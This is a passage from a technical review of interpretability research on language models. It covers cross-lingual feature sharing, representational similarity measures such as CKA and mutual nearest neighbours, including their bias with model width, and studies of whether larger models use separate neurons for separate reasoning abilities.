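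The multilingual test also can't separate meaning from subject matter. A sentence about photosynthesis and one about soup differ in topic as well as meaning, so vectors that recorded only the topic would produce the same result. A stricter test would compare two contradictory statements about photosynthesis in several languages. The test doesn't include a small model for comparison, since the smallest of the four has 27 billion parameters. Ng lists as an open question whether this shared space becomes cleaner in larger models.

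### Do larger models share more between languages?

Anthropic has compared two sizes. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. The features come from a replacement model, which *Circuit Tracing* describes as substituting more interpretable components for a model's MLPs. The researchers ran paragraphs and their translations into French and Chinese through each model and recorded which features were active. They then divided the number active in both versions by the number active in either:

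overlap = features active in both / features active in at least one

Overlap is the number of features a paragraph activates in both languages, divided by the number it activates in at least one. If a paragraph activates 30 features in English and 30 in French, and 20 of them are the same, the overlap is 20/40, or 50%. The overlap between unrelated paragraphs served as a baseline. In both models, overlap was low near the input and output and higher in the middle. The larger model's overlap exceeded the smaller model's by the most for English with Chinese and French with Chinese. The languages in these pairs don't share an alphabet, so similar spellings can't explain the difference.

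This is the most direct evidence that size helps separate meaning from language. The features also affect the output, at least in Haiku, the larger model. When asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, Haiku uses the same features for smallness and oppositeness, then answers in the language of the question. Replacing the oppositeness features with synonym features found using an English prompt made it give a synonym in the other languages too. But the researchers didn't run this test on the smaller model, and two models are too few to establish a trend. Anthropic gives no parameter count for either. The method also trains a separate replacement for each model, which could affect the comparison if one replacement captures shared features better than the other.

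Whether more sharing is "cleaner" depends on which division is meant. A model with one set of features for French and another for Chinese would be highly modular in the sense of property (c), separate components for separate abilities. Haiku is less modular in that sense than the smaller model, because its languages share more of their features. But Haiku more cleanly separates working out the meaning from expressing it in a particular language, and this division is closer to Ng's claim about stages.

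An earlier paper, *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), found much less change with size. It compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (32, 40 and 80 layers). About 90% of their training text was English. In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and had to translate a fifth, such as "fleur" ("flower"). At each layer, the researchers used the logit lens to read the probability of the Chinese answer and of its English equivalent.

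All three model sizes behaved similarly. Neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle and declined, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it and spiked in the last five layers. The tuned lens would have hidden this pattern because it is trained to reproduce the final prediction, so it would have shown the Chinese word in place of the English one.

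Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts, rather than concluding that the model thinks in English. They suggest that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because of the training text. In the 70-billion-parameter model, most of each vector in these layers points in directions that have little effect on the next token. The concept phase starts around the halfway point at every model size. The final spike seems to take a fixed number of layers, so it occupies about 16% of the 32-layer model and 6% of the 80-layer one. Lombardo and colleagues found a similarly fixed last phase in Qwen2.5. The end of the process is more sharply defined in the larger model in that limited sense, but the concept phase doesn't look any purer.

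Training affects sharing as well. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, neurons that respond to several languages are more common and more important in newer models, while those exclusive to one language have less influence. Newer models differ in more than size, so this isn't a test of scale. The dominance of English doesn't seem to cause this sharing, because *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found shared representations even in models trained without a dominant language. Translated texts in the training data don't explain much of it either, according to *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026). That paper also found that sharing was strongest in the middle layers of every model. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) summarises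 several studies in which languages share only some internal components.

If larger models do share more, what they learn in one language should carry over better to others. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) reports that knowledge transfers better in the larger models of every family it tested, with diminishing returns, and *ATLAS* (2025) finds that pairs of languages that help each other in training do so modestly more as models grow. But both papers measure performance, and a larger model might do better in a second language simply because it is better at the task. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) tries to correct for this with a score that compares accuracy in the target language to accuracy in the source language. Suppose a small model answers 40% of questions correctly in English and 28% in Swahili, and a large one 80% and 60%. Accuracy in Swahili has more than doubled, but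 as a share of the English score it has risen only from 70% to 75%. By this score, transfer in Google's Gemma 3 family improves with size much more slowly than accuracy alone suggests. Four recent models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters reach 50 to 80% of their source-language accuracy, so small models already have much of the ability to use knowledge across languages.

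## Do small and large models form the same internal representations?

Similarity measures don't require a researcher to choose a property to look for, as training a probe does. They show whether two models, or two layers of one model, represent the same texts as similar, whatever the reason. If scale makes internal organisation more consistent, which is property (e), the representations of two large models should be more alike than those of two small ones.

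### Two measures of similarity

Comparing activations number by number would be meaningless, because the tenth number in one model's vectors has no special relation to the tenth in another's, and the vectors may differ in length. The most common measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the relations between texts instead. Suppose two models read the same n texts. X is a table of the first model's activations at one layer, with a row for each text and a column for each dimension, and Y is the same for the second model. After subtracting each column's average:

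CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

XᵀY has one entry for each pair of dimensions, one from each model. We compute each entry by multiplying the two dimensions' values for each text and adding up the products. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and stays the same if we rotate either model's activations or rescale them all equally.

For example, three models might process a sports report and a court ruling, each in English and in French. The first model has a single dimension, which is 1 for English and −1 for French. The second also has a single dimension, which is 1 for sport and −1 for law. Multiplying the two models' values for each text gives 1, −1, −1 and 1. These sum to 0, so the CKA between the two models is 0. The third model has both dimensions, and its CKA with either of the others is 16 / (4 × √32), or about 0.71.

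Mutual k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) is a simpler measure. For each text, we list the k texts closest to it in each model and count how many appear on both lists:

score = average over all texts of (shared neighbours / k)

If two models share 7 of the 10 nearest neighbours of every text, they score 0.7. The score depends only on which texts are neighbours, so two models can score 1 even if they place those neighbours at different distances.

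### Why wider models look more alike

CKA has a serious flaw for comparing model sizes, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, explain. It rises with width even when two models have nothing in common. To see why, fill X and Y with independent random numbers that have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and give both tables d columns. Each of the d² entries of XᵀY is a sum of n random products, and its expected square is n, so the top of the formula is about nd². XᵀX has similar entries, except that the d entries on its diagonal are sums of squares and come to about n each. They add n²d, so ‖XᵀX‖² is about nd² + n²d, or nd(n + d), and the same goes for Y. Therefore:

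expected CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d / (n + d)

| Widths of two unrelated models | CKA with 1,000 texts | CKA with 100,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 512 and 512 | 0.34 | 0.005 |
| 512 and 4,096 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 and 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

With many dimensions and few texts, random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Each text then resembles only itself in both models, and CKA counts this as agreement. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which acts roughly like a smaller d, so the bias is usually milder than in the table. The bias also affects models that do share something. With a fixed number of texts, the measured score for two representations whose true CKA is 0.25 approaches 1 as the representations get wider.

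Depth can inflate scores too. Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 80-layer models have 6,400, so the deeper models have many more chances to get a high score by luck.

Nearest-neighbour scores hardly depend on model width. If each text has k nearest neighbours among n texts, unrelated models share k / (n − 1) of those neighbours on average, which is about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,024 texts. Reporting the highest-scoring pair of layers can still inflate the result.

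Gröger and colleagues correct for both width and depth by shuffling the rows of one model's table many times, so that they no longer match the other model's texts, and recomputing the score. They take the value τ that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time, and then:

corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

If a study reports only the highest score among many layer pairs, τ comes from the highest-scoring pair in each shuffled version. Suppose two small models score 0.50 with a τ of 0.34, and two large ones score 0.85 with a τ of 0.80. The corrected scores are 0.24 and 0.25, so nearly all of the rise from 0.50 to 0.85 was due to size.

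### The convergence claim and its re-tests

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020), an early study of size and similarity, used CKA to compare the layers within each of several image-recognition networks. In networks that were large relative to their training data, long runs of layers had nearly identical representations, which appear as bright blocks when the similarity scores are plotted on a grid. These blocks, which look like stages, differed from one trained network to the next, while representations outside them were often similar across sizes. The larger networks therefore had more visible blocks but were not more consistent with one another.

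The best-known claim about convergence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that as models grow and learn from more varied data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. For their most striking evidence, the researchers gave image models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The more capable a language model was, the more closely its groupings of similar items matched those of the image models.

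Gröger and colleagues repeated this with 204 pairs of language and image models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly agreement with the image models correlates with the language model's ability:

| Measure | Correlation before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

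After the correction, more capable language models still match image models more closely in which items they place near each other. The correction greatly weakens the evidence for a shared overall geometry, and the models don't converge on the distances between neighbours.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that even this local agreement is coarse. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 items, and two models may have the same neighbour only because such a small collection contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items and kept k at 10, the agreement between a language model and an image model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) rightly attributes at least part of this fall to the size of the collection, because the ten nearest items in a larger collection are much closer and harder to agree on. But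 pairs of models trained on the same kind of data scored 0.35 to 0.62 on the same test. One such pair was OpenLlama with 3 and 13 billion parameters, so a smaller and a larger language model can agree even on fine distinctions.

It is less clear whether the trend continues in newer models. Koepke and colleagues found that it levels off when they measure ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this levelling off to the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. Across 21 language models, agreement with an image model correlated with accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, at 0.46 with those captions. The correlation was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, both before and after correction, and 0.59 when a model had shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length.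 Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on GSM8K's maths problems, so it seems to follow knowledge of the world more than general ability.

*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, and that this consistency changes with size within a model family. Correcting for these differences changes how the paper interprets the trends with scale. A larger model could agree more with an image model because it is less sensitive to wording, even if its representation of the scene is no closer to the image model's.

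All of this is indirect evidence about whether small and large language models form the same representations. In the re-tests, agreement is related mainly to ability, which rises with size but also with better training. The agreement is also low in absolute terms. On the Wikipedia data, Herbst and colleagues found a best score of 0.143 between Qwen3-8B and an image model, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Language models could all agree this much with an image model and still differ from one another in many ways.

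### Comparing language models with each other

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model, recorded the activations at the last token, and computed mutual k-NN with k = 10 for every pair of layers in every pair of models.

One of the texts advertised a series on training for ice climbing. Of its 10 nearest neighbours at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, 7 were also among its 10 nearest at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which comes from a different company, Google. Many of these neighbours ended with an invitation to follow somebody on Twitter, so a superficial feature may explain the match. But at layer 30 of the Llama model, the text had 10 entirely different neighbours, and 6 of them were also among its nearest at layer 40 of the Gemma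 model. Wolfram and Schein found no superficial feature that these had in common.

In every pair of models, the best matches ran along a diagonal, as they did in the linear maps between two Qwen2.5 models. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which could make a diagonal look more significant than it is. Wolfram and Schein therefore compared each grid with scrambled versions that kept small patches of layers together, and the diagonal was still significant in every grid (p below 0.005). Since k-NN scores hardly depend on width, these results are better evidence of a shared sequence than uncorrected CKA would be.

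The stretching was uneven when the models differed greatly in size. Between the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and the 32-layer Mistral 7B, the early layers matched almost one to one, but many middle layers of the Llama model corresponded to only a few in Mistral. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model, whatever its size, needs about 15 to 20 layers to parse its input, while a small model can do the more abstract work that follows in fewer layers. If so, the last 12 to 17 layers of Mistral 7B would correspond to the last 60 to 65 of the Llama model. This supports a version of Ng's view in which extra layers mainly enlarge the middle. But 15 to 20 layers is about half of Mistral 7B, and much longer than the five- or six-layer input stage that the repetition experiments found in small Qwen3 models.

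The shared sequence doesn't establish that larger models are more alike. *Evolution of LLM Stages*, by Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues, compared Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and reported stronger similarity between the larger ones. But those two are also close in depth, with 28 and 32 layers, and the project mentions no correction for width. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) used CKA to compare 23 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. It found that models from the same family tended to be more alike, and that Gemma models generally resembled the others least.

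How much language models agree also depends on whether a study compares all pairs of texts or only close ones. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) ranked pairs of texts by distance in each of 16 models and correlated the rankings between models. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of web texts but only about 0.10 among the closest pairs. Some of this drop is expected, because close pairs differ little in distance and small errors can reorder them. The drop doesn't contradict the re-test by Gröger and colleagues, which measured how agreement changes with ability, not how strong it is at each distance.

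Wu and Khosla also gave one model a sentence and the other an altered version. Agreement barely fell when "The president advised the doctor" became "The doctor advised the president", but it dropped from 0.43 to 0.18 when they made changes such as replacing "nobody" with "a person". Much of the agreement therefore depends on shared words, so two models can score highly without representing who did what to whom in the same way.

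### Similarity between training runs

Models from different developers differ in data and design as well as size. A fairer test of property (e) is to compare training runs that differ only in their random starting points, and to repeat the comparison at several model sizes.

In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, each run with its own starting weights and order of training data. The runs mostly developed in the same way. Probes for seven properties, including parts of speech and sentiment, improved at similar points in training at every size. The clearest exceptions were two of the ten runs at the largest size, in which the training loss suddenly spiked. The runs therefore learned similar information at similar times, but they could still have arranged it differently, because the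 study compared representations only between successive checkpoints of the same run.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of five training runs at each model size. Early in training, all runs learned how common each word is and became more alike. They then diverged as they began to use context, even though all were still improving. Later, runs of the larger models became more alike again, while runs of the smallest ended training about as different from one another as they had started. This is evidence that size makes behaviour more consistent, but it is weaker evidence about internal organisation, because two models that predicted text perfectly would agree completely even if they computed their predictions differently.

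Evidence from inside the models is mixed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked when Pythia models developed attention heads that focus on the previous token. Runs of the 14-million-parameter model were very similar to one another and clearly different from runs of other sizes. For this one component, larger models varied more between runs but differed less from other sizes. The ratio of the separation between sizes to the spread within a size fell from 11.4 at 14 million parameters to 2.42 at 160 million.

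*Logic Before Language* (2026) compared whole models by computing CKA between all pairs of layers within each run. The resulting grids correlated above 0.99 across three random seeds, so the runs had nearly the same layout of similar and dissimilar layers. But the runs all started from layers already trained on formal derivations, so they may not have been fully independent. Also, if the correlations were high at every model size, scale could have little effect on them.

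### Consistent models without separate stages

Even perfect agreement between models would not show that their stages are separate. Two 12-layer models could both group texts by wording in the first layers and by topic in the last, shifting evenly from one to the other. In a grid comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other, the matches would form a smooth diagonal. If both models instead switched abruptly after layer 6, they would agree just as well, but the matches would form two squares. Both pairs have property (e), but only the second has property (a), sharp boundaries.

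We therefore have to judge how sharp a boundary is by the shape of the grid, not by how high its scores are. In the grid for Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, the later layers come closest to forming a square, because they are all fairly similar to one another. Those layers may form a distinct stage, but the pattern could also appear just because later layers make small additions to the residual stream.

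## Do larger models use separate neurons for separate abilities?

Similarity scores can't be used to test property (c), separate components for separate abilities, because two models can group texts in the same way regardless of which neurons each one uses. Researchers have to find the neurons that support each ability, compare these sets of neurons, and ablate them. If modularity rises with scale, different abilities should share fewer neurons in larger models.

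Transformers can develop some modularity that nobody built into them. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, studied Google's T5 and a related model, Switch Transformer. Some of Switch Transformer's layers divide their neurons into groups called experts, and each token passes through only some experts. T5 has no experts, so the researchers used an algorithm to group its neurons after training. They measured how well each neuron's activation predicted the answers to 576 yes-or-no tasks of three kinds: telling two senses of a word apart, judging whether a stated fact is true, and standard tests of language understanding. Tasks of the same kind shared more of their most predictive neurons than tasks of different kinds did, and these neurons clustered in particular experts. Disturbing 3% of the experts brought performance close to guessing. The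 grouping was largely settled after 15% of training, long before the roles of individual neurons were. But some neurons served several kinds of task, and the study didn't compare model sizes.

### Finding the neurons behind a task

Han and colleagues used 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain. Eight tasks test language, 20 test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine test physical reasoning and nine test social reasoning. Every task consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. In an arithmetic task, the model completes "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". In a social task, Ali has either won or lost a competition, and the model predicts how Ali feels. For each model, the researchers used only the pairs in which it answered both prompts correctly, and dropped any task where it did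 so on fewer than 60% of pairs.

The direct way to test a neuron would be activation patching, with the new activation taken from the alternative prompt. A model of this size has over a million neurons, so patching them one by one would take too long. Attribution patching estimates the effect for all of them at once:

score = (activation on original prompt − activation on alternative prompt) × gradient

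The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the original answer rises as the neuron's activation rises. For example, "The keys on the table" needs "are", while "The key on the table" needs "is". Three invented neurons might give these results:

| Neuron | Activation for "keys" | Activation for "key" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the plural and affects the verb | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
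| Responds to the plural but doesn't affect the verb | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Affects the verb but responds equally to both | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the first neuron gets a positive score. Han and colleagues calculated each neuron's score at the last token of the prompt and added up its scores over all the pairs in a task. They took the highest-scoring 0.1% of each model's neurons, which is 1,311 neurons in the smallest of their six models and 2,523 in the largest. They measured the overlap between two tasks with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. Anthropic used the same index for features in different languages.

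### How separate are the domains?

Averaged over the six models, the overlap was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. We can compare these figures with chance. If each set contains m neurons, a thousandth of the total, two random sets share about m/1,000 of them:

chance overlap = (m/1,000) / (2m − m/1,000) = 1/1,999, or about 0.05%

The sets of important neurons for tasks from different domains overlap about 60 times as much as random sets would. In the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, two random sets would share one or two neurons. The actual sets share about 80 if the tasks come from different domains and about 260 if they come from the same one. Random sets are a lenient baseline, because the important neurons for reasoning are concentrated in the same mid-to-late layers. But even if these neurons all lay in one quarter of the network,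 chance overlap would be only 0.2%.

Domains are therefore partly separate. A domain is more like a loose cluster of tasks than a single module, since two tasks from the same domain share less than a quarter of their top neurons.

To test for causal effects, Han and colleagues ablated the top neurons for one task while the model did another, replacing their activations with those from the alternative version of the second task. If multiplication relies on the top addition neurons, for instance, this gives the model information about the wrong multiplication problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't.

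| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

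Language is the most separate domain. The evidence that social reasoning is separate is weaker, because the difference between its two ablation effects is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The overall averages give most weight to formal reasoning, because its 20 tasks account for 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs. Many of those pairs are closely related tasks, such as addition in digits and addition in words. If every domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

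The size of these losses also depends on the method. Replacing the neurons' values with alternative ones pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, whereas setting them to zero only removes their contribution. In Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning was 32.9 points with replacement but 6.2 with zeroing. The contrast between domains appeared with both methods.

It is much weaker among less important neurons, as Han and colleagues found when they varied how many neurons they kept for each task:

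| Share of neurons kept | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

When each task's set grows to 5% of neurons, sets for tasks from different domains overlap almost as much as sets for tasks from the same domain. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance accounts for only a small part of this change. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating sets of this size lowered performance by 43.0 points on tasks from the same domain and 16.6 points on tasks from other domains. The most important neurons for a task are fairly specialised, but a much larger group of less important neurons contributes to many kinds of task.

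The three kinds of reasoning have separate neurons in the same layers. Language is the only ability that also has many important neurons near the input. The result supports property (c) but does not add to the evidence for sharp boundaries between stages. It is compatible with Ng's account, in which a single stretch of layers does the reasoning, because that stretch could contain separate neurons for each kind.

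### Could the separation be an artefact?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so their neurons might overlap because of shared vocabulary rather than shared reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by sorting the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap and, separately, by prompt similarity. They scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. Neuron overlap scored 0.78, and the best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39.

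These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. Most arithmetic tasks end in a number, so a neuron in a late layer that promotes certain digits would score well on all of them whether or not it helps with the calculation. Some of the overlap within formal reasoning may therefore come from shared outputs. Repeating the test with tasks from different domains that share answer words would show how much of the overlap shared outputs explain.

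A more basic limit is that the score depends on differences in activation, so attribution patching misses neurons that both versions of a problem need equally. The third neuron in the invented example affects the verb but scores zero because its activation is the same for both prompts. If all four domains relied on such neurons, the overlap figures wouldn't show it.

There is evidence that models have shared machinery of this kind. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons, broadly defined to include channels in the attention part, that are highly active on four prompts covering general knowledge, maths, code and multilingual questions. In the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B, switching off 90 of these "keystone neurons", out of more than 1.2 million neurons, reduced accuracy to zero on tests of all four abilities. Switching off 90 random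 neurons had little effect on accuracy. Compared with most other neurons, keystone neurons are strongly active and their activity varies little, so many of them would probably get low attribution scores.

However, a model that scores zero has stopped giving usable answers, since guessing would get about a quarter of the knowledge test's four-option questions right. The zero scores therefore do not show that the ablated neurons do any reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, the same ablation also reduced every accuracy score to zero, but the model still predicted ordinary text fairly well, with perplexity rising only from 15.7 to 19.5. The keystone neurons may keep activations in a range that the rest of the network can use. Different abilities can all depend on such neurons and still have separate neurons of their own, but damage to the shared neurons would harm every ability.

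### Why other studies find less separation

Before Han and colleagues' work, *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, 2024) used a method from brain imaging called a localizer. It selects the units whose activations differ most between normal sentences and lists of made-up words. Ablating these units harmed performance on language tasks, which was evidence that they were specialised for language.

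The same approach largely fails for reasoning. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tried it on 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. To find units for social reasoning, they compared stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph. For maths, they compared hard sums with easy ones. Ablating the 1% of units that responded most did no more damage than ablating random units. On a set of maths problems, ablating the least responsive units did the most damage. Ablating the units selected for maths also harmed social reasoning more than ablating those selected for social reasoning.

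These results don't contradict those of Han and colleagues, because the methods differ in two ways. A localizer doesn't use gradients, so it would select the second neuron in the invented example, which responds to the plural but has no effect on the verb. Jamaa and colleagues also ablated entries in the output of whole layers, whereas Han and colleagues ablated neurons inside the MLPs. Every component writes to the same residual stream, so we expect its entries to be more mixed than MLP neurons.

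Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, raise a further problem with the localizer evidence. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so they tend to stand out in any comparison of activations. Setting these units to zero badly damages a model's performance on any task. The loss of language ability that AlKhamissi observed might therefore come from these outliers.

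Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each circuit is a set of connections between attention heads and whole MLPs that reproduces at least 85% of a model's performance on one task. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as verb agreement, and five tested its use, such as recalling capitals or tracking which box holds an apple. The median overlap was 15% between circuits for two form tasks, 11% between circuits for two use tasks, and 11% between a circuit for form and a circuit for use. By this measure, there is hardly any division between form and use.

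A division did appear when the researchers ran one task's circuit on another task. Circuits for form worked better on other tasks about form than on tasks about use, and circuits for use worked better on other tasks about use. Two circuits can evidently do similar work while sharing few connections. Given Han and colleagues' results, low overlap among the five tasks about use is also expected, because those tasks mix several kinds of reasoning. Hanna and colleagues treat each MLP as one component, so two tasks that use different neurons in the same MLP would appear to share it.

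As the first section described, abilities that share neurons may still occupy separate directions in a model's activations. Saha and colleagues tested this in three language models, looking for one set of directions that represents a sentence's grammar and another that represents its meaning. They then used each set to search for sentences with the same grammatical template or the same meaning. A selectivity of 1 means that only the intended set finds the match, and 0 means that both sets do equally well:

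| Model | Grammar, by unit | Meaning, by unit | Grammar, after linear transformation | Meaning, after linear transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Grammar and meaning are mixed at the level of individual units but largely separate after a linear transformation, even in the smallest model. A flexible transformation might create such a separation where none exists, so Saha and colleagues tested the method on an image model. They tried to separate an image's exact content from its category, which is impossible because the content determines the category, and the method correctly failed. The language results come from searches rather than ablations, so they show that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the model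 uses them separately.

### Does separation grow with size?

The six models that Han and colleagues tested span a fivefold range of sizes, and their supplement gives results for each:

| Model | Parameters | Overlap within and across domains | Ratio | Accuracy lost within and across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 24 billion | 11.1%, 3.2% | 3.5 | 23.5, 3.8 points | 6.1 |
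| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 12.4%, 2.6% | 4.8 | 24.0, 2.1 points | 11.4 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 13.9%, 2.3% | 5.9 | 26.4, 2.1 points | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 11.7%, 3.3% | 3.5 | 18.2, 2.8 points | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 14.2%, 3.5% | 4.1 | 25.8, 2.3 points | 11.2 |
| Mistral Large | 123 billion | 12.5%, 2.9% | 4.3 | 23.1, 2.7 points | 8.5 |

Separation doesn't rise steadily with size. It is strongest in a 32-billion-parameter model, and the 70-billion-parameter model shows about as much as the smallest. The two Qwen2.5 models are the closest to a controlled comparison, and the larger one is slightly less modular by both ratios. The larger Mistral model is more modular than the smaller one, but Mistral released it half a year earlier, so the two may differ in training as well as size.

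Two features of the design make small differences hard to interpret. Each model was tested only on tasks where it passed the accuracy threshold, so the tasks differ between models. OLMo 2, which has the highest ratios, passed on only 35 tasks, while the larger Qwen2.5 passed on all 46. Keeping a fixed 0.1% of neurons may also lower the ratios of larger models. If a task needs about the same number of important neurons in any model, the sets from Mistral Large, which are nearly twice as big as those from Mistral Small, will include more of the less specialised neurons. When Han and colleagues doubled the share they kept from 0.05% to 0.1%, the average ratio fell from 5.4 to 4.3. A modest increase in modularity with size could therefore go unnoticed.

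Han and colleagues used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 as their small model. Its top neurons separated language from the other domains but didn't distinguish the three kinds of reasoning. These neurons overlapped 2.7 times as much within domains as across them, but only 1.6 times as much when the researchers left out the language tasks.

This is weak evidence for a trend with size, because GPT-2 couldn't do the reasoning tasks. It got both versions of a problem right for 77% of the language pairs but only 3 to 9% of the reasoning pairs, where chance is 25%, because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. A model that doesn't reason about physics has no neurons for physical reasoning to find. Han and colleagues present the result as a control to show that the data and method don't produce the modular pattern by themselves, and it works well for that purpose. But GPT-2 is only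 one old model, and it differs from the others in skill and training as well as size. A recent small model that can do the tasks would be a better test of the effect of scale.

Their explanation of modularity doesn't predict whether larger models should separate abilities more or less, either. Predicting the end of a detective novel can require logic, physics and an understanding of motives at once. Separate neurons would stop these computations from interfering with each other and let the model learn about one domain without overwriting another. A larger model has more neurons to set aside for each domain, but it also has more room to keep computations apart within shared neurons, so it may have less need for separate ones.

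Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, claim that separation strengthens with scale. They compared models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on English, Spanish, Chinese and code. For each domain, they selected the 2% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in it. Ablating these neurons greatly harmed predictions in that domain and hardly affected the others. The average harm, after subtracting the effect of ablating random neurons, was 1.82 nats in the smallest model, 2.19 in the middle one and 3.37 in the largest. Each nat lowers the probability the model gives to the right token by a factor of about 2.7.

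But the three models come from three families: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. Most of the increase also comes from the Mistral model's loss of 8.58 nats on Chinese. On the other three domains it lost an average of about 1.63 nats, less than the smallest model's average over all four. The smallest model, Qwen2.5, is from Alibaba, a Chinese company, and probably learned from much more Chinese text, so it may have more ways of processing Chinese. The share of neurons with more than 60% of their activity in one domain did not rise with size either. It was 1.14% in the Qwen model, 0.65% in the Llama model and 0.84% in the Mistral model.

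The same study found no neurons this selective for academic subjects such as biology or history, although a probe could tell the subjects apart with more than 85% accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separate neurons form only where the training data uses different tokens, as French and Chinese do. That seems too strong, given that Han and colleagues found separation between kinds of reasoning expressed in English. Academic subjects also differ from abilities, since a biology question and a history question may both mainly require recalling facts. The two studies use different measures as well, and a neuron can be about equally active in every subject yet affect the answer in only one. Both studies found a link between code and maths. Ablating the code neurons lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 16 to 24 points more than ablating random neurons did, and Han and colleagues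 found that code and arithmetic share neurons.

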